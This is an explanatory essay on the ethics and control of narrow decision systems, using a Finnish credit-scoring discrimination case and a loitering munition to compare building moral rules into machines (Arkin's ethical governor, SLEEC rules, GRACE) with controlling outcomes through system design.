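# Ethics and control of narrow decision systems that are not moral agents

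## Narrow decision components and moral agency

A decision component is a part of a larger system that makes one narrow kind of decision. For example, a bank's credit software approves or refuses loans, and the fire-control computer on a warship's gun chooses which incoming missile to shoot at. Loan officers and gunners once made these decisions, and in many places still do. People can expect more than correct decisions from a loan officer, who can see that an applicant has a claim to fair treatment and has to answer for ignoring it. They can't expect this of credit software, so the ethics of decision components is about where the restraint a person could have exercised should come from instead.

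Philosophers and engineers have worked on the question since the early 2000s, mostly under the names machine ethics and robot ethics. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, pointed out that "ethics in robotics" can mean the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat robots. Asaro wanted all three handled together, with the robot seen as a socio-technical system, meaning the machine plus the people and organisations around it. For a credit scorecard, the pressing question is how to divide the moral work between the scorecard and its people, rather than how people treat it. Two cases will show where the division could fall.

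### An approval algorithm

In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a thinly populated part of Finland, who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company used its own records, a credit data file that lists payment defaults, and a score from an outside provider. The man had no defaults in either set of records, so the decision depended on the score. The provider's system awarded points for his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody asked about his income. His result fell short of the company's criteria, but a woman or a Swedish speaker with otherwise identical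 details would have met them.

People set every one of these steps without needing to know that the man existed. Staff at the scoring provider chose the characteristics and the points. Managers at Svea Ekonomi decided to rely on the score and not to ask about income, and they set the criteria for a loan.

Most credit scoring uses better data than this but works the same way. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual for US bank examiners, describes application scoring as adding up points for length of employment, income, time at the current address, and owning or renting a home. A scoring company or the bank's own staff may build the model. The score is an estimate, and a cut-off turns it into a decision. Each bank's management chooses its own cut-off according to how much risk of loss it will accept, so one bank may approve a score that another refuses.

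The newest score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency, shows how fine-grained the choices are. SCHUFA says the score runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria. PwC Legal reports that a consumer with no payment disruptions gets 264 points on that criterion. Someone who has settled a default gets 100 points at first, 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unsettled default.

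Often one firm produces the score and another sets the cut-off, which makes it hard to say who decided. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The partners could not have explained the score either, because they did not have the weightings. Yet the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes.

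### An autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have had guns of this kind for decades. The American Phalanx, for example, uses radar to search for, track and fire on incoming missiles. Using such a weapon against missiles over open sea is morally easy to judge, but using one for an attack on land is harder.

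A commander releases a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target, over a stretch of road. It is set to attack armoured vehicles for the next two hours. Its camera picks up a shape, which may be an armoured vehicle or a farm tractor towing a water tank. Software compares the shape with a stored target profile and produces a match value of 0.91. The munition dives because the value is above the engagement threshold of 0.90, the shape is inside the permitted area, and the two hours have not run out. It kills whoever is in the vehicle and perhaps people beside it.

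Here too, people made the decisions at every stage except the last. Engineers picked the sensor and the training images. Military staff defined the target profile, and someone set the threshold at 0.90 rather than 0.97, accepting more false matches in return for fewer missed tanks. Lawyers and procurement officials approved the weapon, and the commander chose the road and the hour, but no one chose this vehicle. The other large difference from the credit case is that a refused applicant can complain, as the Finnish man and the German woman both did.

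### What moral agency requires

A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, contrast it with a minimal agent, which has states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own, but does not respond to moral considerations. They follow the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza in dividing that response into two abilities, recognising moral reasons (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). A person can have one ability without the other. For example, someone with a compulsion may see clearly that they ought to stop but be unable to.

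The Finnish scorecard already fails at receptivity. It had inputs for sex, age, language and residence, but none through which the unfairness of using them could affect the result. Even if the applicant had written an excellent letter on equal treatment, the scorecard could not have taken it into account. Likewise, if the munition's software only has categories for vehicles, it cannot recognize that a soldier climbing out of one with raised hands is surrendering.

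An engineer can of course add a category. With enough pictures of people surrendering, and a rule that blocks attacks on them, the weapon will hold fire in many cases where a decent soldier would. It is doubtful that this amounts to recognising a reason. With the rule reversed, the same software would hunt surrendering people just as reliably, and nothing in the component would stand in the way. The person who saw the moral reason was the engineer who wrote the rule. (Brutal training can do something similar to soldiers, one might reply. But a soldier can come to see that the training was wrong, and that is the ability in question.)

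It is less clear whether these components are even minimal agents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mostly treat fully autonomous machines as minimal agents, but not semi-autonomous ones, and they concede that machines that are fully autonomous across a wide range of areas are rare if they exist at all. There is some case for saying that a munition that tracks a vehicle and steers toward it represents its surroundings and pursues an end, but almost none for saying so of a table of points. The question matters little here, because a minimal agent cannot respond to moral reasons either.

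An organisation that uses a narrow decision component may be a moral agent even though the component is not. Many philosophers regard corporations and states as moral agents because their collective procedures can produce decisions that no individual member supports. On that view, a bank can have moral obligations to an applicant that its software cannot have.

### Moor's four kinds of machine

Between a plain tool and a moral agent there is room for intermediate cases. In 2009 the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted them like this:

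- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicitly ethical agent* has ethical considerations in its design, usually to do with safety or security. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and it checks that the customer has the money.
- An *explicitly ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor's example comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
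- A *full ethical agent* can make such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

The Finnish scorecard was an ethical impact agent with harmful effects. If its designers had blocked the use of sex and mother tongue as inputs, it would have become an implicitly ethical agent without gaining any understanding.

People disagree about which systems belong in the explicitly ethical class. Moor wanted machines that act *from* ethics, not merely in accordance with it, and thought sophisticated ones were still science fiction. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) require only that a system explicitly consider right and wrong as part of its decision process. Engineers have already built some systems that meet this standard. One of Dennis and Fisher's examples is a program that ranks a robot's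 possible moves by Asimov's laws when a person is heading for a dangerous spot. The program compares options on measures its programmers chose, so it seems much closer to acting in accordance with ethics than to acting from it. Because these systems are not full moral agents, Dennis and Fisher make the developer or deployer responsible for ensuring that the reasoning is ethical. They add that most experts think no existing computer system is a full moral agent to any meaningful degree. That point is contentious, but any hard cases are among systems far more general than a scorecard or a munition.

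Moor questioned whether ethical decisions require inner awareness. A chess program has none, yet it plays well if it gets the right information and processes it properly, and he saw no reason for ethics to be different. This seems right about competence. But a chess program has no obligation to play well, and people expected the loan officer to understand the obligations that came with the job. Moor also distinguished competence from the question of who should decide. A person could have good reason to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were perfectly able to choose it for her.

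### Duties and blame

Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation, such as a lender's obligation not to discriminate among next year's applicants. Backward-looking responsibility begins once the time to meet the obligation has passed, and it makes the agent a candidate for praise or blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks link both kinds to moral agency. Others link them less closely, notably Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argue that an artefact can count as a source of moral good or evil without being open to blame.

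For blame, philosophers generally require three things, though they argue about the details of each:

1. Agency: the candidate is a moral agent.
2. Causal control: the candidate performed the action or brought about the consequence.
3. Knowledge: the candidate knew that the action was wrong or its consequences unacceptable, or should have known.

A scorecard is not a moral agent, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it *exempt*, as a small child is. Exemption differs from an *excuse*, which applies to a moral agent in particular circumstances, such as coercion or ignorance that was not their fault. A *justification* means the agent did nothing wrong, as when someone breaks a promise because their mother needs urgent care.

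A manager at a lender might buy a score like the Finnish one without asking what goes into it. The manager is a moral agent and helped cause the refusals. Not knowing the inputs is a poor excuse, because the manager could have learned them by asking one question. In the weapon case, the conditions are more spread out across people. The engineers knew the error rate but had never heard of the road, while the commander knew the road but had no say over which vehicle the munition would pick. Some philosophers conclude that blame can be fitting here even though there is nobody to bear it, which they call a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that such gaps exist. They see instead a control gap, in which the control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate.

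### Outcomes and side constraints

Two people can agree on every fact about a refusal and still disagree about whether it was wrong. One may judge a way of deciding by its outcomes, preferring whichever has the better balance of good and bad results. The other may hold to what Robert Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results that those results cannot outweigh.

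A simplified version of the Finnish refusal, with invented numbers, considers only the applicant's sex. A lender earns €5 on every €100 loan that is repaid and loses €95 on every loan that defaults. Among applicants without a credit history, 4 in 100 women and 6 in 100 men default. Lending to 100 women therefore yields 96 × 5 − 4 × 95 = €100, while lending to 100 men yields 94 × 5 − 6 × 95 = −€100. A lender that considers only its own profit will refuse the men.

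A fuller count of outcomes has to include the 94 men who would have repaid and are now refused loans. If each of those refusals does harm worth more than about €1.06, the total favors lending instead, and the lender ought to lend. With 10 defaults in 100, the total would probably favor refusing again. A side constraint against treating people worse because of their sex gives the same verdict in all of these cases.

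The actual case involved both. According to the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's account on the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the lender defended its method on economic grounds. Finland's discrimination tribunal nevertheless prohibited the method in 2018, with a conditional fine of €100,000. AlgorithmWatch reports that men default more often than women, but the tribunal still ruled out the use of sex, as a side constraint would require. Its objection to the use of residence was partly about accuracy, which someone who cared only about outcomes could also raise. It held that a person's ability to repay does not follow from where they live, even statistically.

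A constraint can have exceptions and remain a constraint. According to the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, banks may use a prohibited criterion only where the law itself provides a justification, and extra profit alone is not one. An absolute rule also need not be a moral one. An unsettled default blocks the SCHUFA score regardless of the other eleven criteria, and that rule protects lenders. Hard stops are easy to write into a component, but someone still has to ask which ones it needs. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) found that, eight years after the tribunal's ruling, some lenders had never assessed their scoring criteria against discrimination law.

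A scorecard or a munition will stay within moral constraints only if people make it do so, and they disagree about how. Some would build the constraints into the component, for example with an ethical governor, a module that checks each proposed action against explicit rules and blocks any that break them. Supporters of outcome control think the component needs no morality of its own if designers keep the harms of the whole system within acceptable limits. Supporters of meaningful human control want the system to respond to relevant human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to a person who understands it and can answer for it. Others would refuse to delegate certain decisions to a machine, above all the decision to kill, however well it performs.

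## The case for building moral rules into the machine

Engineers who want moral rules inside a decision component rarely expect the component to understand them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects the views of eight people who work on or write about machine ethics. Two of them, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, hold that an ethical machine lacks the qualities that would make it responsible for its actions. They think this is good, because they don't want a machine that can act badly and they want the people who designed and built it to take the blame for any misconduct. Someone who doubts that such rules are duties can still agree with the Andersons that a machine will behave better with the rules than without them.

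### Foresight, speed and inspection

Designers can't list every situation a component will meet, but they can write a rule for a type of situation, and the rule then covers cases that nobody pictured. An engineer who blocks attacks on surrendering people doesn't have to imagine each road and each soldier. The Andersons have their machines learn a principle from clear cases on which applied ethicists agree. That principle then drives all of the machine's behaviour, and the Andersons report that in their own projects it has worked in situations they had not anticipated.

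Ben Byford, another of the eight, worries that systems with only safety features may do nothing in a case their code doesn't cover. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, that doing nothing is also a moral choice. If a lender's software stalls on an unusual application, the applicant goes without the money just as if the lender had refused.

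A separate argument is that some machines act too fast for people to supervise. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to act, and Byford adds self-driving cars and stock-trading algorithms as examples. If a moral check has to come between the machine's proposal and its action, and no person is quick enough to make it, the machine has to make it. This argument is convincing for the last moments of a munition's dive. It is much less convincing for a loan, since most applicants can wait a day for a loan officer, although a large bank may receive too many applications for people to check.

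People can read explicit rules, and this is the argument that carries over best to both cases. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that arise when one trained network handles both the task and the ethics. Nobody can see the grounds of a decision, so the people it affects have nothing definite to contest. The network's moral behaviour tends to break down in unfamiliar conditions, and anyone who wants to certify it has to examine the whole network, because it has no separate moral part to test.

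Engineers can also prove things about explicit rules. In model checking, a common kind of formal verification, a program checks that a property holds in every state that a model of the system can reach. The roboticist Alan Winfield designed a "consequence engine", which a robot uses to simulate the outcome of each possible action and filter out the bad actions. The computer scientist Louise Dennis and colleagues then developed ways to verify the ethical decisions of such machines, according to the history in *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026). Such a proof covers the rules and the model, but it can't establish that the robot's camera captured the scene correctly.

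### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied these ideas to weapons. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot could in one respect behave better than a soldier. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence. A robot has no need to protect itself, so its designers can make it put civilian lives above its own survival. (They add that nothing guarantees anyone will build it that way.)

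In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues completed a prototype of the ethical governor, with funding from the US Army. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out, and whenever the proposal is to use lethal force, it runs through four checks in a fixed order:

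1. The perception system has labelled the target, for instance as a combatant, and attached a measure of certainty to the label. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The governor tests every active prohibition. Each is a logical formula, such as "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark", and if even one comes out true, the attack is off.
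3. At least one active obligation must be true, for example an order to engage enemy convoys in a given area. An attack that is merely permitted does not go ahead.
4. The governor searches the available means of attack for the one that does the least harm to bystanders and buildings while still achieving the aim. It compares the expected harm with a limit that rises with the military importance of the target. If every option exceeds the limit, there is no attack.

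When a check fails, the governor suppresses the action and notifies the planning software and the operator, identifying the constraint responsible. If a target the robot had already identified has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is supposed to call friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

The third check is unusual because it also requires a positive ground for using force, whereas most safety devices allow anything they have no reason to stop. Arkin and his colleagues wanted this partly for the sake of responsibility, since someone must have written the obligation that licensed the attack. The prohibitions that encode the laws of war are kept in a permanent store, which can be changed only with a second person's authorisation, while the orders for a particular mission are kept in a temporary one.

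The designers demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The software beneath the governor proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it under the rule on cultural property. In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

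The taxi example shows how the design combines two kinds of ethics. The prohibitions work as side constraints, so no military gain can justify an attack on the hospital. The system then calculates outcomes, and the people in the taxi had only this calculation to protect them. The limits in the calculation were invented for the demonstration. In a real weapon, someone would have to decide how many bystander deaths to accept for a given target and enter that number in a table.

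All of this depends on the first check. The designers said a major assumption of their research was that a machine could accurately tell targets from everything else in the confusion of battle, which they expected to become possible eventually. If the loitering munition's software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle with enough certainty to pass that check, every later rule will treat the tractor as an armoured vehicle.

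### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's critics had asked who would answer for an unlawful attack by such a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that blaming the commander would be unfair, and that using the machine was therefore wrong. Arkin and colleagues replied with another piece of software, the responsibility advisor, which requires a particular person to accept responsibility before the mission can start.

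The operator logs in with a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and the system checks these against a database. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The system shows the obligations that would permit force one at a time in plain language, each followed by real cases that raised similar ethical problems. The operator must acknowledge each obligation. The system then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

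This scheme requires whoever formulates a rule and whoever translates it into code to accept responsibility for it, along with the operator. An operator can't knowingly accept rules that might change during a mission, so Arkin and colleagues also kept machine learning out of the ethical components, apart from one that may adjust the rules between missions in ways the operator can inspect.

The design also lets operators override the governor, either to stop an attack it has allowed or to release one it has blocked. One operator can stop an attack at once, but releasing a blocked one requires coded authorisation from two people, who must first be shown which rules they are about to break. The system also reports the release to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser still to leave out the option to release blocked attacks, so that the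 only possible error would be a failure to fire.

In the only test, which was limited, an experimenter posed as a new user and went through two missions, one based on the cemetery case and one on helicopter footage in which a pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. Later experiments would have to show whether it makes real operators follow the law more closely. The screens record that a person accepted the rules, but not whether the person read them.

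### Rules enforced while the system runs

By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. More recent work has moved toward rules that a system can enforce and people can revise while the system is running. One line of research uses SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each rule has a default and a series of exceptions, in the form "if this, then do that, unless something else, in which case do another thing".

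In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine such rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with their exercises and meals. A separate program monitors the situation, works out which obligation applies and has the robot carry it out ahead of its other tasks. In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the program picked the expected obligation every time. The program took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The time needed to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of their number, but the rule sets people have written so far are small enough that this doesn't matter.

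The conditions in these tests were simulated, and De Sanctis and colleagues derived the expected answers from the rules themselves. The perfect score therefore shows only that the program follows its rules, and it would have scored just as well with bad ones. To check the content of the rules, the researchers interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. These experts suggested several changes and disagreed about whether refusing to share a patient's data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or is just a legal requirement. The team also tried one rule, without its timing conditions, on a real humanoid robot.

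That rule makes a good test of the claim that people can inspect explicit rules. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to proceed.
- If they have physical problems from the exercise, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

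In the formal version, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too. So if a patient finishes every repetition and then feels unwell, the robot moves on to the next exercise and does not call a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to keep the robot from interrupting sessions needlessly, and they say that its main program, not these rules, should handle severe physical problems. They may be right, but a reader can find this gap in a few minutes by working through the rules by hand, which nobody could do with a trained network. The 750 successful tests did not reveal the gap because the program was doing exactly what the rule required.

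### Three rules for an approval algorithm

The same design works for loans if a refusal takes the place of an attack as the action that needs checking. Suppose a lender puts a governor between its scoring software and the letters it sends out, with these rules:

1. If the software proposes a refusal and the applicant's sex, mother tongue or place of residence affected the score, then block the refusal and send the application to a loan officer.
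2. If the software proposes a refusal without an accepted ground, such as an unsettled default or repayments too large for the applicant's income, then send the application to a loan officer, unless the income is missing, in which case ask for it and score the application again.
3. If a refusal has passed the first two rules and the applicant could afford a smaller loan, then offer that loan, unless the applicant has already turned one down, in which case refuse and state the ground.

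The rules follow the order of Arkin's checks: a prohibition, a requirement for a positive ground, and a search for the least harmful option. A certainty check could come before them and send scores very close to the cut-off to a person. The prohibition would have blocked Svea Ekonomi's refusal of the Finnish applicant. If his score had still been too low without those characteristics, the requirement for a positive ground would have made the software ask about his income, since no default justified the refusal.

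This set of rules is small enough to verify by hand. It has five yes-or-no conditions, which make 32 combinations: whether a forbidden characteristic affected the score, whether there is an accepted ground, whether the income is missing, whether a smaller loan is affordable, and whether the applicant has turned one down. When the software proposes a refusal, 20 combinations lead to a loan officer, 4 to a request for income, 2 to a smaller loan and 6 to a refusal. Checking all 32 proves that the rules never lead to a refusal when a forbidden characteristic affected the score. A model checker does the same for systems with too many combinations to write out.

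The proof covers only the rules, and the first rule depends on a fact that a lender may not have. For example, the lenders that used SCHUFA's score could not have applied this rule without the score's weightings. To enforce it, a lender would need a contract that gives it those weightings.

Lending also has no safe default like the one that keeps the weapon's governor simple, which is to hold fire when in doubt. A lender that does nothing has in effect refused the loan, and one that approves every doubtful case will leave some people with debts they can't repay. That is why, under the first two rules, the decision so often goes to a loan officer. If the designers give hard cases more moral weight, the lender will have to employ more people to decide them.

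### Governors that learn

The case for building in moral rules starts from the claim that designers can't foresee everything, yet somebody has to think of all these rules. A rule can cover situations its author never imagined, but only if the author thought of the right categories. Jahn and colleagues accept that a fixed set of rules would have to capture the whole moral complexity of its setting from the start, and they think it hardly ever will. Several recent designs therefore have the system learn part of its ethics.

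Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on a collection of everyday moral judgments. It reads a description of a robot arm's next task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. A formula turns this into a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (the model's uncertainty) + 0.2 × (the variance of its probabilities)

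If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The underlying classifier was right in about 73% of test cases. It missed about a third of the ethically sensitive cases (419 of 1,285) and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. Its performance on unfamiliar examples got worse as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the training examples. The rest of the evaluation used simulated tasks.

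A filter that misses a third of the cases it is meant to catch is a poor replacement for written rules. It also lacks their main advantage, which is that people can inspect them. People can inspect the filter's formula and threshold, but not the moral judgment, which happens inside the language model. The last two terms of the formula also work against each other, because the variance is highest when the model is most certain.

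GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, keeps the moral rules readable and lets people add to them case by case. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, and a decision-making module, which can be any AI system, chooses the most useful action among them. A guard then blocks the chosen action if it isn't permissible. A moral advisor, who might be a single supervisor or a committee of experts, oversees the system from outside. When the system does something wrong, the advisor specifies what it should have done and why, and the moral module adds this to its rules.

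Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It begins with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, so the moral module adds a rule requiring this and ranks it above privacy. Later a patient sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with the rule about wishes, and nobody has ranked those two, so the moral module passes on both options as permissible and the decision-making module picks one.

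So in the hardest case of the example, the part of the system meant to assess only usefulness makes the choice. Jahn and colleagues see some benefit in this, since that part may be better at estimating how serious the danger is. It is still an odd result for an architecture designed to keep moral reasoning separate. A designer could avoid it with a rule that sends every unranked conflict to a person.

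In the example, the system gets the rule only after it has done the wrong thing. Finland's discrimination tribunal acted much like a moral advisor when it prohibited the scoring method three years after the refusal, and later applicants could benefit. If a munition learned this way, someone could die before each new rule was added, unless all the mistakes happened in simulation.

The 2026 paper on GRACE reports no measurements. GRACE has two early implementations, one for large language models and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an earlier version of the second, where a "moral judge" corrects the agent. If the agent has put another duty above rescuing someone and the judge objects, the agent ranks rescue higher from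 then on. The method guarantees that the agent's reasoning will match the judge's correction whenever the same morally relevant facts recur, but not that the judge was right or that the agent will recognise the facts.

### Does safety need moral machines?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that the whole project lacks a good justification. They go through six reasons that machine ethicists have given for it and find none of them adequate. Until somebody offers better ones, they say, commercial development should stop.

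Some critics are least patient with the claim that machines need ethics to avoid hurting people. Lawn mowers and lifts can hurt people too, and engineers fitted guards and door sensors to prevent this. Other dangers call for limits on where people use a machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. These critics argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that the word "moral" only encourages people to imagine that the machine cares about them. They think machine ethicists who want something more than safety should explain what it is.

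They treat unpredictability in the same way. The engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, could not predict its moves, but this did no harm because it could only place stones on a board. A machine also doesn't need moral reasoning just because it works where lives are at stake. A therapy dog in a care home doesn't need it. Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, doesn't need it either, because a human operator makes the decision.

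The replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected disagree with one another. Winfield agrees that explicitly ethical machines are not inevitable, doubts that using them in the real world would be wise, and rejects complexity as a reason for building them. He also pointed out in 2019 that there was no commercial development to stop, since the only examples were a few laboratory prototypes. The philosopher Fabio Fossa answers the point about Corti by noting that it only gives advice, so it leaves the moral part of the job with the operator. If engineers automate the whole job, the moral part goes to the machine, whether or not they have provided for it.

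Fossa also has the best answer on safety. A robot could feed a very ill patient gently and without any risk of injury. If the patient, whose mind is clear, decides to stop eating and the robot carries on feeding her, nothing unsafe has happened, but many people would think it wrong. Similarly, no guard or sensor would have helped the applicant in the Finnish scorecard case, because the wrong lay in the reasons for the refusal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety, so it is hard to see why engineers should aim only for safe machines.

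The machine doesn't necessarily have to reason about ethics itself. Another contributor, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas, thinks machines need explicit moral reasoning only when they can learn about any subject and act freely in the world. In a limited field, programmers can apply the moral principles themselves and give the machine simple instructions of the form "if the facts are these, do this". Rosas gives the example of a cash machine, and a credit scorecard is similarly simple.

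Much of the disagreement about narrow components is over what to call the rules. Arkin's governor and the three lending rules consist of such instructions, and a critic could call them guards without changing any code. The practical choice is whether to keep the rules in a separate module, where outsiders can read and change them, or spread them through the rest of the design. The case for a separate module is strong when many people have a stake in the rules, as borrowers and regulators do, and accepting it doesn't require believing that the module is a moral agent.

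Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to restrict the setting suits some components better than others. A scorecard is already almost as confined as AlphaGo, since it can only produce a number. A munition over a road may encounter farmers, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and it needs another rule for each. A navy that lets its automatic guns fire only at missiles over open sea is following the advice, and its guns need hardly any moral rules.

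## The case for controlling outcomes through system design

For every decision component, supporters of outcome control would work out what harm the whole system could do and how much of it is acceptable, then design the machine and its conditions of use to stay within that limit. A navy limits harm in a similar way when it fires some guns only over open sea.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary coffee machine that has no coin slot. People stand in front of it, and its program determines who gets coffee. They eventually notice that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, yet its effects are discriminatory to the people in the queue. Evans and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict what such a machine can do until it causes as little harm as possible, and that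 it needs no ability to judge its own conduct. Their proposal for cars still puts restrictions into the program, some of them inspired by Kant and Mill, but the designers do all the moral thinking. The Finnish scorecard was much like this coffee machine.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give this approach a philosophical basis. They define a control gap as a shortfall between the control an agent has over what it causes and the moral control it needs, which is the ability to respond to moral reasons. A machine without that ability should at least imitate it, so a munition should spare a surrendering soldier even though it can't understand the reasons for doing so.

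One account of how much control is enough starts with a drunk driver. Alcohol has weakened his ability to notice reasons and react to them in time, so he has less control than he should. That explanation may not apply to a machine, which never had the ability. But the drunk driver also exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk, and a machine can do that too. By contrast, a sober, careful driver may hit someone because the sun was in her eyes. Nobody is to blame for that accident, so the risk she imposed was acceptable, even if the result was terrible. An agent therefore has a control gap if and only if it poses more risk than is acceptable for an agent of its type.

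Critics took this to mean that a machine is good enough once it makes fewer mistakes than a person. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher. People may forgive a flaw that is part of being human, but they have less reason to forgive the same flaw in a machine that engineers could have built without it.

Control gaps make wrongdoing more likely and people can prevent them, so someone ought to do so. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the duty of moral control, a second-order duty to make sure that an agent is in a position to meet its other obligations. A moral agent has this duty towards its own conduct, as a driver does before starting to drink. For a machine, the duty falls on its enablers, the people who design, build, buy, authorise or regulate it. Designers, engineers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine works, and regulators for whether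 and where anyone may use it. Public bodies that shape its surroundings, such as the local governments that maintain roads, share the responsibility.

A control gap can exist before it harms anyone. A manager who buys a credit-scoring system that counts mother tongue has already failed in their duty, even if no Finnish speaker has applied yet. If the gap then leads to a refusal, the manager is directly to blame for the gap and indirectly to blame for the refusal. This is partly why Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think they can do without the notion of responsibility gaps, which they consider incoherent.

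They say little about what level of risk is acceptable. They infer that the sober driver's risk was acceptable from the fact that she wasn't to blame for her accident. An engineer choosing between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.97 can't wait for an accident and then ask whether anyone was to blame.

### Four ways to close a gap

Enablers can close a gap by giving the machine more control or by reducing the control it needs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two methods of each kind:

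- *Moral agency.* Engineers turn the machine into a moral agent that can handle the risks it creates.
- *Meaningful human control.* Operators who understand the machine can correct it, so that machine and operators together emulate moral control.
- *Safety engineering.* Engineers surround the machine with barriers. A proactive barrier prevents an accident, such as software that caps the financial risk an employee can take. A reactive barrier limits the damage afterwards, as a backup generator does in a power cut.
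- *Social control.* Laws or industry rules change the circumstances in which the machine works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Nobody knows how to make a moral agent out of a narrow component such as a lender's table of points, and the lender would have little use for one. It is much more practical to build safeguards into the system around the component. Software could keep a munition inside the permitted area, and a small warhead would mean that a mistake kills fewer people. A lender could ask about income before refusing anyone and offer an appeal quick enough that the applicant can still make the purchase.

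Arkin's ethical governor would also count as a barrier. Supporters of outcome control have no reason to oppose rules inside the component if those rules reduce harm, but they reject the assumption that the component is the natural place to start.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method for finding which barriers a system needs. Older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part will fail, and combine the estimates. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that these older methods miss because every part worked as intended.

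During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front of him, as instructed, and fired a dummy missile. Nobody involved seems to have known that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was in a bad position. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile. In a less alarming case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars while they were on a ferry, and tow trucks had to pull them off.

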